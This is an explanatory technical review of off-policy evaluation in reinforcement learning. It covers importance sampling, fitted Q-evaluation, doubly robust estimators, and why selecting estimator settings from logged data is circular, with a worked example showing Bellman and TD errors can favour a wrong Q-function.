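# Choosing an off-policy estimator and its settings when the true policy value is unknown

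## Estimating a policy's value from logged data

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions that a different rule made. A hospital may want to know how patients would fare under a new dosing rule before any patient receives it, and an online shop may want to know what a new way of ranking products would earn. OPE is a problem in reinforcement learning (RL), the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. It arises whenever trying the new rule is, in the words of *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), "expensive, risky, or unethical/illegal". Much RL research doesn't need OPE, because researchers can run their decision rules in a simulator as often as they like. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) points to medicine, education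 and recommendation systems as fields where simulation is rarely an option, because the environment includes people, who are hard to simulate accurately.

Researchers have devised dozens of estimators for OPE. These estimators often give different answers, and most have settings that change the estimate. Comparing the estimates with the new policy's true value would show which estimator is best, but the logged data don't contain that value.

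### States, actions, rewards and values

At each step in RL, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. In an example from Steier (2025), *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a patient's vital signs are the state and the treatment is the action. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

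Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. The value of a policy π is the discounted sum of rewards that it would collect on average:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

We want to estimate the value of the target policy from a log produced by the behavior policy. Some estimators need whole episodes from the log, while others work with separate transitions (s, a, r, s′), which record a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

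Many estimators go by way of a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from starting in state s, taking action a, and following the target policy from then on. Averaging it over the starting states and the target policy's first actions gives J(π). The true Q-function is the only function that satisfies the Bellman equation at every state and action:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action that the target policy takes in the next state s′. The equation requires the value of a situation to equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, on average. For any other function the two sides differ somewhere, and the gap is its Bellman error. (Measuring that gap from a log is harder than it looks, because the log usually shows a single next state where the equation calls for an average; this is the double sampling problem.)

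Coverage is how far the log includes the states and actions that the target policy would reach. The occupancy ratio for a state-action pair is the share of discounted time that the target policy spends there, divided by the pair's share of the log. If the target policy spends 10% of its time at a pair that makes up 1% of the log, the ratio is 10, and if the log never includes the pair, the ratio is infinite. Jiang and Xie use the largest ratio as a measure of coverage. In their error bound for one group of Q-function estimators, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to this largest ratio. Cleverer analysis does not repair poor coverage, which, as Steier notes, the analyst inherits from the behavior policy.

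### Five families of estimators

**Importance sampling** reweights the logged episodes so that, on average, they look like episodes of the target policy. At each step, the probability that the target policy gives to the logged action is divided by the probability that the behavior policy gave it, and the product of these ratios is the episode's weight. The average of weight times discounted reward over all episodes is an unbiased estimate of J(π), provided the behavior policy had some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take. Because the ratios are multiplied, the variance of the weights can grow quickly with episode length. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists every weight for a small engine-replacement problem in which the behavior policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target policy always picks one of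 them. Each ratio is therefore 2 or 0. After four steps, eleven of the twelve logged episodes have weight 0 and the other has weight 16, so the estimate depends on that episode alone and is 2.97, while the true value is 2.05. The variance of the weight is 3 for two-step episodes and 1,023 for ten-step ones.

The usual remedy for high variance is to cap the weighted rewards at some clipping level. This adds bias, and the analyst has to choose the level because the method doesn't determine it. If actions are continuous, the analyst also has to choose a kernel bandwidth, which sets how close a logged action must be to the target policy's action to count as a match. If nobody recorded the behavior policy's probabilities, the analyst needs to choose a model to estimate them. The weighting scheme itself also has several variants to choose from.

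**Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE)** learns the Q-function by repeated regression. It starts from a function that is zero everywhere. In each round, it computes the reward plus γ times the previous round's estimate at the next state for every logged transition, then fits a new function to those numbers. Averaging the final function over starting states gives the policy value. FQE doesn't multiply importance ratios, so long episodes reduce its accuracy less. But the analyst has to choose a function class (in practice, the type and size of a neural network), a learning rate, a batch size and a stopping time. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) capped FQE at 160 rounds in Mountain Car, a standard control problem, and at 600 in the Atari racing game Enduro.

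Jiang and Xie recount a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showing that FQE can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimization and a one-parameter function class that contains the true Q-function. The class must also be able to represent the target of every intermediate regression. In ordinary regression, an analyst who suspects underfitting can enlarge the network, because a richer class comes at least as close to the truth. This is not safe with FQE, because a richer class may violate the requirement on intermediate targets more badly than a smaller one. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that FQE was fairly robust to the number of training steps, but leaves the choice of its other settings as an open problem.

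**Occupancy-ratio methods**, also known as marginalized importance sampling, reweight the logged data without multiplying ratios across steps. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) replaces that product with an estimate of how often the target policy visits each state at each step, and proves an error bound that grows only polynomially with episode length. Jiang and Xie use a problem with one state and two actions, where the behavior policy picks each action with equal probability. If the target policy always takes the same action, ordinary importance weights reach 2^n after n steps, while the occupancy ratio stays at 2 for the chosen action and 0 for the other.

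In larger problems, the ratio must be estimated with a fitted model. Many of these methods use one function class for the ratio and another for the functions that check whether the ratio is consistent with the logged transitions. The analyst chooses both classes, along with regularization strengths and often a kernel. Voloshin and colleagues found the version they tested highly competitive over long horizons in small tabular problems, where a table can store a separate number for each state. When the states were images, a good kernel was hard to find and the method could perform worse than other methods.

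**Learned simulators** are used in the model-based approach. The analyst fits a model of the rewards, the transitions and the conditions that end an episode, then runs the target policy inside the model and averages the results. The settings are those of any predictive model, such as architecture, number of training passes and the rule for stopping early. Simulators that engineers build by hand also tend to have settings that prior knowledge alone cannot determine, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*.

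**Doubly robust estimators** combine a Q-function with importance weights. For a single decision, the estimate from each logged case is the Q-function's prediction for the target policy plus a correction. The correction is the importance weight times the difference between the observed and predicted rewards. The 2015 doubly robust paper extended this method to sequences of decisions. An accurate Q-function keeps the corrections and their variance small. If the Q-function is poor but the weights are correct, the corrections remove its bias on average.

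Rawat tested the claim on 500 simulated logs of a 16-step problem. With a wrong Q-function and correct behavior probabilities, the bias was about −0.02. With a correct Q-function and wrong probabilities, the bias was 0.08, which was not distinguishable from zero, but the typical error was more than eight times larger than in the first case. With both wrong, the bias was 1.7. Getting either one right therefore protects against bias, but does not ensure that the typical error is small.

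A doubly robust estimator has the settings of both its parts, and many versions add more. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine importance-sampling and model-based estimates. Their estimator, MAGIC, uses importance weights for the early part of an episode and the model for the rest, and the user has to supply the set of switching points it considers. Another hybrid, Switch-DR, uses the model wherever a weight exceeds a threshold the user chooses.

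Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods across eight environments and found no clear winner. The most dependable, MAGIC with an FQE Q-function, came within 10% of the best performer in 30% of conditions. Rawat's simulations suggest why general advice is hard to give. The ranking of estimators depended on whether the model of the environment was right, which an analyst with only a log does not know. At 64 steps, an estimator that fitted a tabular model had a relative error of about 3%, while plain importance sampling was off by 285%, but that model could represent the environment exactly. In the 16-step test with a wrong model, the same kind of estimator had a bias of 0.38, while the doubly robust estimator with correct weights had almost none.

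### Estimating, choosing a policy, choosing an estimator

The literature uses OPE for several purposes, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The basic task is to estimate the value of one target policy π from one log, using one estimator. The estimator succeeds if its estimate is close to the policy's true value, J(π).

Policy selection is the choice of which of several policies to deploy. The policies may come from the same training algorithm run with different settings. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) contrasts this with supervised learning, where performance on held-out examples is enough to make the choice, and notes that most papers on offline RL avoid the problem by reporting results for the best settings. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) is a study of bus control, where bad policies could disrupt a live service.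 It therefore ranks its policies by the average value that the training algorithm assigns to them at the end of training, then tests the ranking in simulation.

Policy selection depends only on how the policies rank, so an estimator that overrates every policy by 20 points still picks the right one. But selection requires broader data than estimating one policy's value, because the log has to cover every policy in contention. Jiang and Xie give the example of choosing among several actions, one of which appears only a few times in the log. If that action is poor but its few logged results happen to be good, it can rank first, however much data there is on the good actions.

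Estimator selection means choosing which of several estimates of a fixed target policy's value to believe. Liu and colleagues call it the secondary task, with policy selection as the primary one, and describe it as even less studied. An error of 20 points matters here even if the estimator would have ranked other policies correctly. The rest of the discussion concerns this task, which also arises within the other two because both require an estimator whose settings have already been chosen. Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, remarks that FQE, like other OPE methods, has settings that must be chosen, and that this undermines its use in real applications. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same criticism of occupancy-ratio methods. Researchers are still working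 on the problem, as in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

Recent practice in choosing settings varies. Voloshin and colleagues took theirs from publications, released code and consultation with the methods' authors. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) introduces an estimator whose full tuning grid has 2,520 combinations, and chooses among them by their squared error in five pilot runs. This works in an experiment where the true policy value is known. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tunes Switch-DR's threshold on the log itself, using an estimate of the squared error. An analyst who doesn't know the true value can do this too, though the result is only as good as the error estimate.

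Later sections use Liu and colleagues' formulation of estimator selection. Each estimator produces a candidate, which is either a Q-function or a simulator. A selector is a rule that picks one candidate using only logged data, preferably data not used to produce the candidates. The rule does not depend on how the candidates were produced, so choosing between two FQE runs with different learning rates is the same kind of problem as choosing between two entirely different methods. Selecting among simulators can also be treated as selecting among Q-functions, since running the target policy inside a simulator yields a Q-function.

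### A running example

The simplest useful example has two candidates, one of which is exactly right. Suppose every episode starts in state A, which gives no reward and leads to B or C with equal probability. B gives a reward of 10, C gives 0, and both end the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. Each state allows only one action, so we can write Q(A) for the value of that action in A.

The Bellman equation gives the true values directly. Episodes end after B or C, so Q(B) = 10 and Q(C) = 0. The state after A is worth 5 on average, and discounting by one step gives Q(A) = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Since every episode starts in A, the policy value is also 4.5.

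| State | Reward | What follows | Share of logged transitions | True Q-function | False rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B or C, equal chance | 1/2 | 4.5 | 3 |
| B | 10 | end | 1/4 | 10 | 7.5 |
| C | 0 | end | 1/4 | 0 | 2.5 |

The rival is too low at A and B and too high at C. An analyst who chose it would report a policy value of 3, which is a third below the true value.

Each state has only one action, so the target and behavior policies are identical and every importance weight equals 1. The log includes every state that matters, so coverage is not an issue yet. Estimating the policy's value is trivial here, because averaging the discounted rewards from complete episodes gives 4.5 without a Q-function. The example is useful for testing whether a selector prefers the true Q-function to a false one when the only difficulty is the random step from A. If it prefers the false one,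 the data are not the cause.

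## Why validating a value estimator is circular

In most of machine learning, choosing settings is routine. A hospital that wants to predict which patients have sepsis can train several classifiers, set aside 10,000 patients whose diagnoses it knows, and count each classifier's mistakes on them. The share of mistakes is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on new patients of the same kind. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate for one classifier is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability. If the hospital compares 100 classifiers, all 100 estimates are within 2 points with the same probability. The bound holds for any kind of classifier, and the check has no settings of its own.

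Validating a prediction model on held-out patients works because the right answer is known for each patient. For a value estimator, the right answer is J(π), which the log does not contain. Held-out rewards are not a substitute because they come from the behavior policy, and the target policy may choose a different action from the same state, as Tang and Wiens (2021) point out in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The held-out regression error inside FQE is not a substitute either, because the regression targets are partly FQE's own estimates, and a Q-function can fit them closely and still be wrong.

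### The argument in three premises

The case for circularity has three premises:

1. To rank estimators by accuracy, an analyst needs the true policy value, or an unbiased stand-in for it with little noise.
2. Offline data contain neither.
3. Any selector is therefore an estimator itself, with settings that need another selector.

**Premise 1** comes from simple algebra. In the running example, one candidate puts the policy value at 4.5 and the other at 3. The first is closer if the true value is above 3.75, so the analyst only needs to know on which side of 3.75 the truth lies. A stand-in can settle that. If Ĵ is an unbiased estimate of J(π) that is independent of the candidates, then for a candidate's estimate v

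E[(v − Ĵ)²] = (v − J(π))² + Var(Ĵ)

The variance term is the same for every candidate, so an unbiased stand-in ranks them correctly on average, and cross-validation against an unbiased estimator relies on this. Bias does not cancel. If the truth is 4.5, a stand-in that is always 1 too low comes out at 3.5 and makes the rival look better, however large the log. Noise also matters, because the analyst sees only one draw of Ĵ. If the noise is normally distributed, the analyst picks the wrong candidate 16% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.75 and 47% of the time with a standard deviation of 10.

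The first part of **Premise 2**, that true values are unavailable in the offline setting, is hardly in dispute. Researchers who need true values get them by leaving that setting. For *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine and colleagues ran every policy for 100 episodes in its environment. They used only simulated environments because true values for many policies are difficult to obtain on robots. The second part, that the logged data provide no good substitute for true values, is an empirical claim, and the obvious way to test it is with importance sampling.

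The regress starts at **Premise 3**. The estimators that avoid importance sampling's variance have their own settings. If we use these estimators to tune policy training, Liu and colleagues ask, "who tunes their hyperparameters?"

Paine and colleagues had already run into this problem when they used FQE to rank policies trained with different settings. For two of their three training algorithms, the rank correlation between FQE's estimates and the true values was above 0.9 on most tasks. But they used default settings from existing code for FQE itself, and wrote that "an important remaining challenge is how to choose hyperparameters for FQE". Zhang and Jiang quote this remark in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and call the result a "chicken-and-egg situation".

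A safeguard for a value estimator can add another setting to validate, which is easy to overlook. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* uses a fixed network size for FQE in its experiments because it is unclear how to choose one. To guard against divergence, it also rejects any policy whose estimate exceeds the largest possible value by more than 100. That cutoff is a new setting, and the logged data don't determine it either.

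In practice an analyst stops validating at some point, usually by accepting a default or a rule of thumb. Validation becomes circular if the analyst stops at the same kind of estimator as the one being tested. For example, an FQE run that estimates the policy value at 3.2 will favor an FQE candidate that estimates 3 over one that estimates 4.5. If the run and the favored candidate share a flaw, their agreement is no evidence that the candidate is right.

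Still, a selector can be useful despite the regress. Its settings might matter much less than the settings it helps to choose. Ordinary validation might also work at some level, as it does for the selector IBES, whose remaining settings belong to a regression with fixed targets. So premise 3 is a default expectation about selectors, and it can be overturned for a particular method by showing where the regress ends.

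### Importance sampling as a stand-in

Suppose the target policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the behavior policy takes the same action half the time. An episode has a nonzero weight only if the two agree at every step. Over 20 steps, the probability of this is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one logged episode in a million. A log of 10,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of containing even one match. In the other 99% of cases, importance sampling estimates the policy value as exactly 0. If there is one match, its weight is 1,048,576, and the estimate is about 105 times that episode's discounted reward. The estimator is still unbiased, but a single log is useless for ranking candidates.

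Twenty steps is a realistic length. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) studied the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, for up to 20 steps, a policy chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs. The only reward comes at the end, +100 for survival and −100 for death. The researchers split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a treatment policy from 80% of them and estimating its value from the rest.

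Without normalized weights, the importance-sampling estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of ±100. Normalizing the weights adds some bias but makes the estimates more plausible. Even then, the estimates for the learned policy, the physicians' policy, random treatment and no treatment were too close together and too variable for firm conclusions. A learned simulator gave much steadier estimates, but they were far too optimistic. It put the learned policy at about 70, while the physicians' policy was worth about 30. As Gottesman and colleagues explain, a value of 70 would require no deaths and an average stay of less than six steps. The importance-sampling estimates were therefore too noisy, and the simulator's too biased, to stand in for the true policy value.

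More recent work has the same difficulty. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) evaluated a treatment policy on 500 held-out patients. They report an effective sample size of 1.9, meaning that the weighted episodes carried only as much information as 1.9 equally weighted ones. Even a policy trained to imitate clinicians had an effective sample size of only 2.46, because small differences at each step compound over a long stay. They also cite a study in which 2,531 admissions had an effective sample size of 3.33.

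Pei and colleagues based their main results on a doubly robust estimator and FQE, both of which estimated a higher value for their policy than for the clinicians' practice. The doubly robust estimator uses the FQE model's predictions, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge, so this agreement is weaker support than it seems.

Remedies for the noise have settings of their own. Tang and Wiens describe a common remedy, "softening" the target policy so that it takes a different action with a small probability ε. Episodes that don't match the original policy then get nonzero weight. The rule of thumb is an ε of 0.01. With two actions that the behavior policy takes equally often, this hardly helps, reducing the variance of the 20-step weights from about 1,050,000 to 703,000. An ε of 0.2 reduces it to about 470, but the softened policy then follows the original for all 20 steps in only about 1% of episodes,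 so the analyst gets a steadier estimate of a different policy's value. Finding the best compromise would require the true value, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate.

Premise 2 is weaker when episodes are short or the policies are similar. If the behavior policy agrees with the target policy at 90% of steps, about 12% of 20-step episodes match the target policy at every step. With 50% agreement over five steps, about 3% match, so a log of 10,000 episodes has around 300 usable ones. For a single decision, such as which article to show a visitor, importance sampling may be all the validation an analyst needs.

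### Two worlds with the same log

Lack of overlap can also make every method fail. In the running example, suppose that recording always stops when an episode reaches C. The log then shows that A leads to C half the time and that B gives a reward of 10, but it never shows the reward for C.

In one world C gives a reward of 0 and the policy value is 4.5, while in another C gives a reward of 10 and the policy value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The two worlds produce identical logs. Suppose the candidate estimates are 4.5 and 9. Since a selector uses only the log, it must behave the same way in both worlds, so picking 4.5 is wrong in the second world and picking 9 is wrong in the first. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the probabilities of error in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A larger log doesn't help either, because it would only contain more episodes that stop at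 C.

An analyst could easily get an answer here without noticing the problem. Dropping the incomplete episodes leaves only those that went through B, and their average is 9. Counting the missing rewards as zero gives 4.5. Both steps look like routine data cleaning, but each assumes one of the two worlds. With a neural network, the assumption might be harder to see, because the network might predict a reward near 10 for C if C's recorded features resemble B's.

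Information from outside the log can break the tie. If the analyst knows that C's reward never exceeds 2, the policy value is at most 5.4, and 4.5 is clearly the better candidate. Observing C's reward in a single new episode would also settle it. Without such information, the log supports at most a range. If C's reward can be anything from 0 to 10, the policy value is between 4.5 and 9.

The problem persists if the missing outcome is extremely rare. An appendix proof in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* uses a chain of states where the target policy always takes the behavior policy's least frequent action. Any other action leads to a dead end with no reward. Only the last state gives a reward, which averages 1/2 in one environment and slightly less in another. If there are A actions and H steps, at most one logged episode in A^H follows the whole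 chain, and all the others have the same distribution in both environments. With two actions and 20 steps, that is again about one in a million. In this environment, even a cleverer estimator could not avoid importance sampling's need for so much data.

Guarantees for learning from a log generally require more than good coverage and a function class that contains the optimal value function. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this for the related task of learning a good policy. Even when both conditions hold, the amount of data needed in the worst case still grows with the number of states, which can be enormous.

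### Ranking policies instead of estimating values

The main theorem of *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (AAMAS 2026) shows that, in the worst case, ranking policies is no easier than estimating their values accurately, even though policy selection needs only the ranking.

The proof turns any method for choosing between policies into a method for estimating values. The analyst starts with an environment and a target policy π whose value J(π) is unknown, and adds a new starting state with two actions. The first action pays a reward r, which the analyst sets, and ends the episode. The second pays nothing and leads into the original environment. A policy that takes the first action is worth r, and a policy that takes the second and then follows π is worth J(π), so choosing the better policy reveals whether J(π) is above or below r. The analyst knows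 everything about the new state and can therefore add its transitions to the log without collecting new data.

The rest of the proof uses binary search. Suppose the value is known to lie between 0 and 10 and is really 4.5 (ignoring the discount for the extra step). With r = 5, a reliable method selects the known reward, so the value is at most 5. With r = 2.5, 3.75 and then 4.375, it selects π. These four comparisons narrow the value to between 4.375 and 5, and ten would narrow it to within about 0.01. The proof allows for mistakes when the two policies are nearly equal. If the value of each selected policy is within 2ε/3 of the better policy's value, the final estimate is within ε of J(π).

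In the worst case, therefore, choosing a policy cannot need much less data than evaluating one. It is easier to prove that choosing doesn't need much more, since an analyst who can evaluate every policy accurately can pick the one with the highest estimate. The theorem and the chain of states above together imply that, for some problems, any selection method needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length.

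The same search would work on an estimator selector that always picks whichever of two proposed values is closer to J(π). If the selector is given 2 and 8, its choice shows whether J(π) is above or below 5. Further pairs would narrow the range until the value was known, so such a selector would itself be a value estimator and just as hard to build. Practical selectors have narrower guarantees. Liu and colleagues, for instance, assume in their analysis that the true Q-function or simulator is among the candidates. Invented pairs like 2 and 8 break that assumption, so the guarantee does not apply and the search fails.

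Many cases can be easy even when a worst-case theorem holds. If all the candidate policies have the same value, any choice is correct, even if that value is very hard to estimate. The experiments in the same paper range from easy to hard. On two simple control problems, with about 1,000 episodes that covered all the candidate policies, FQE chose policies close to the best. On the Atari games Seaquest and Breakout, whose datasets were not designed to be difficult, the rank correlation between FQE's estimates and the true values of 90 policies was 0.12 and 0.02 respectively (1 is a perfect ranking).

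### Which premise each method rejects

Premise 1 does not hold when selecting by Bellman error, because without knowing the policy value we can still test a Q-function against an equation that only the true Q-function satisfies everywhere. It also does not hold when selecting simulators by fit, because this scores predictions of the next state, which the log records. The batch value-function tournament weakens premise 3 by building the function class it needs from the candidates themselves, leaving the user little or nothing to tune. Tournaments that use the candidates or their differences as critics also weaken premise 3, and *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* reduces the check to averages over held-out transitions. Methods that estimate each estimator's squared error weaken premise 2, because they use an imperfect stand-in and try to account for its noise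 or bias. Trying policies in the real environment gives up the offline setting that premise 2 assumes, and *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to divide a limited number of trials between evaluating policies and improving them.

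## Bellman error as a validation score

An analyst who doesn't know the policy value can still check how badly a candidate violates the Bellman equation. Written out, the Bellman error of a candidate Q is

ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

and the usual score is the mean squared Bellman error, the average of ε² over the states and actions in the log. The candidate with the lowest score wins.

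This only makes sense if a false candidate cannot score zero. Write Δ for the value error, which is the candidate minus the true Q-function. Subtracting the true Q-function's Bellman equation from the definition above gives

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)]

If the Bellman error ε is zero for every state-action pair, then the value error Δ at each pair is γ times an average of the value errors one step later. With γ = 0.9, the largest value error is at most 0.9 times itself, so it must be zero, and the candidate is the true Q-function. This argument requires zero Bellman error even at pairs missing from the log.

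In the running example, the rival's Bellman error is 3 − 0.9 × 5 = −1.5 at A, −2.5 at B and 2.5 at C. Half the logged transitions start in A and a quarter each in B and C, so the mean squared Bellman error is 4.25. The true Q-function scores 0, so it ranks first.

### The double sampling problem

The trouble is the expectation in the Bellman error. A hospital's log shows what happened to one patient after one treatment. It doesn't show the average outcome for patients in exactly the same condition. The obvious substitute is the TD error, which uses the one next state that the log does show:

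δ = Q(s, a) − (r + γQ(s′, a′))

For a given state and action, the TD error is right on average, because its expectation is the Bellman error. Its square is not. Call the target Y = r + γQ(s′, a′). Q(s, a) is a fixed number and Y is random, so

E[δ²] = (Q(s, a) − E[Y])² + Var(Y) = ε(s, a)² + Var(Y)

Averaging over the log, the mean squared TD error equals the mean squared Bellman error plus the average variance of the target.

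A similar variance term appeared when an unbiased estimate replaced the policy value, but it didn't affect the comparison because it was the same for every candidate. Here the term differs between candidates because the target includes each candidate's own values for the next state. A candidate can therefore improve its score by assigning similar values to all possible next states, even if their true values differ.

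The running example shows the effect:

| Logged transition | Share of log | True Q-function: TD error | Squared | Rival: TD error | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1/4 | −4.5 | 20.25 | −3.75 | 14.06 |
| A to C | 1/4 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| B to end | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| C to end | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Mean | | | 10.125 | | 6.78 |

The false rival wins, 6.78 to 10.125. All of the true Q-function's score is variance, because it correctly gives B and C very different values. The rival's score is 4.25 of squared Bellman error plus 2.53 of variance. These are expected values, so a larger log would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. If we search over all Q-functions for the lowest mean squared TD error, we get about 7.8 for B and 2.2 for C instead of 10 and 0. (The value of A stays at 4.5, which is a coincidence of this symmetrical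 example.)

The name "double sampling" comes from the textbook solution, which is to draw two independent next states for the same state and action, compute a TD error from each, and multiply the two errors. The expected product is exactly ε² because the independent noise averages out. This is easy with a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but a log allows it only where the same state recurs. State A recurs in the running example, so averaging its TD errors before squaring would fix the score. Clinical logs rarely contain such repeats because two patients rarely have identical vital signs.

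The problem also disappears if the environment and the target policy are deterministic, since the TD target then has no variance. Many standard RL benchmarks are nearly deterministic, so the TD error can look better on them than it would in a clinic.

### Small Bellman errors can hide large value errors

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) argues that the Bellman error would be a poor guide to accuracy even if we could compute it exactly.

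One reason an inaccurate candidate can have a low Bellman error is that the Bellman error compares the candidate's value now with its value one step later. If both are too high by a similar amount, the errors mostly cancel. For example, with γ = 0.99, a candidate that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 everywhere. A candidate that is off by 1 in a random direction at each state and action is just as inaccurate, but its absolute Bellman error averages 1, which is 100 times as large.

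A candidate whose values are far from the truth can also have a low Bellman error. Fujimoto and colleagues consider a candidate with a constant error of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Its Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. The candidate with random errors of size 1 has the same absolute Bellman error on average, although its values are 100 times closer to the truth. If we shrink the constant error to 50, the Bellman error falls to 0.5, and the candidate with the constant error scores better than the one with random errors.

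Episodes in that example never end. When an episode does end, there is no next value to cancel the error. In the running example, adding 1 to every true value produces a Bellman error of only 0.1 at A, but 1 at B and C. Cancellation is therefore most dangerous in long tasks where few logged transitions are near the end of an episode.

How much can the two errors differ? Fujimoto and colleagues prove that

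max|ε| / (1 + γ) ≤ max|Δ| ≤ max|ε| / (1 − γ)

where each maximum is over all states and actions. They give a similar result for averages over the states and actions that the target policy visits. With γ = 0.99 and an average absolute Bellman error of 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. It follows that a lower maximum Bellman error guarantees a lower maximum value error only if it is lower by a factor of more than (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 199. For γ = 0.9 the factor is 19.

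An exactly correct candidate has a Bellman error of 0, and with full coverage no incorrect candidate does, so cancellation can't hide the correct one. Cancellation matters when every candidate is wrong and the analyst wants the least wrong one, which is the usual situation in practice.

The other reason a low Bellman error doesn't guarantee accurate values is missing data. The proof that zero Bellman error identifies the true Q-function needs the equation to hold everywhere, but we can check it only at the states and actions in the log. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The log contains one transition, from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.9, a candidate that assigns 9 to the first state and 10 to the second has zero Bellman error on this log, because 9 = 0.9 × 10. A candidate that assigns 900 and 1,000 also has zero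 Bellman error.

The running example has the same weakness if recording stops whenever an episode reaches C. For any number x, a candidate with Q(C) = x, Q(B) = 10 and Q(A) = 4.5 + 0.45x satisfies every equation we can check against the log. Infinitely many candidates therefore score perfectly, and their policy values have no upper or lower limit. This is the two-worlds problem again, and no formula for combining Bellman errors can solve it.

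#### The MuJoCo experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues looked for both problems in five standard tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which a simulated body learns to move. The target policy was a fully trained expert, and the behavior policy was the same expert with noise. At a noise level of 0.1, the behavior policy took a random action 10% of the time and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its other actions. Since the simulator and the target policy are deterministic, the TD error equals the Bellman error and double sampling is unnecessary.

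They compared FQE with Bellman residual minimization. Both methods train a Q-function using the mean squared TD error, but FQE holds the next-state value fixed while it fits the current one, whereas residual minimization adjusts both. They measured Bellman error on separate test data and found the true values by running the target policy. Value errors below are given as fractions of the average true value.

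| HalfCheetah data | Residual minimization: Bellman error | Value error | FQE: Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| Noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| Noise 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1,219.08 | 0.18 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

At noise 0.1, FQE's Bellman error is about 680 times that of residual minimization, but its value error is about a third as large. A selector based on Bellman error would therefore choose residual minimization, the less accurate method. As the noise increases from 0.1 to 0.5, residual minimization's Bellman error falls by more than 95% while its value error rises. FQE was more accurate on every noisy dataset in all five tasks. On Humanoid at noise 0.1, the value errors were 0.03 for FQE and 0.69 for residual minimization, while their Bellman errors were 137.83 and 0.53.

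The design of the data helps explain this, because the added variation makes every logged action differ at least slightly from the expert's. Each logged transition therefore relates the value of a logged action to the value of the expert's next action, for which the log has no equation. Residual minimization can set those next-action values to whatever makes the equations balance. FQE can't do this, so it has to rely on the network generalizing sensibly from similar actions.

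The ratio of value error to Bellman error can vary widely even when no relevant transitions are missing from the data. For Q-functions trained on a single 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode from the target policy, the ratio of average value error to average Bellman error came close to both of its theoretical limits, 0.5 and 100, depending on the training method.

These experiments are a severe test of Bellman error, because one of the two candidates was trained to minimize it. Fujimoto and colleagues found that, without noise, Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated among Q-functions from the same training method. This is probably because one method tends to make similar kinds of errors, so cancellation affects all its Q-functions alike. An analyst might therefore have some success using Bellman error to choose among runs of one method, provided the log resembles the target policy's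 behavior. Using it to choose between different methods is riskier, and a candidate trained by residual minimization should not be in the comparison at all.

### Estimating the expectation by regression

Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) defend the Bellman error in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*. They argue that earlier studies got poor results partly because those studies used squared TD errors, which are a poor measure of the Bellman error.

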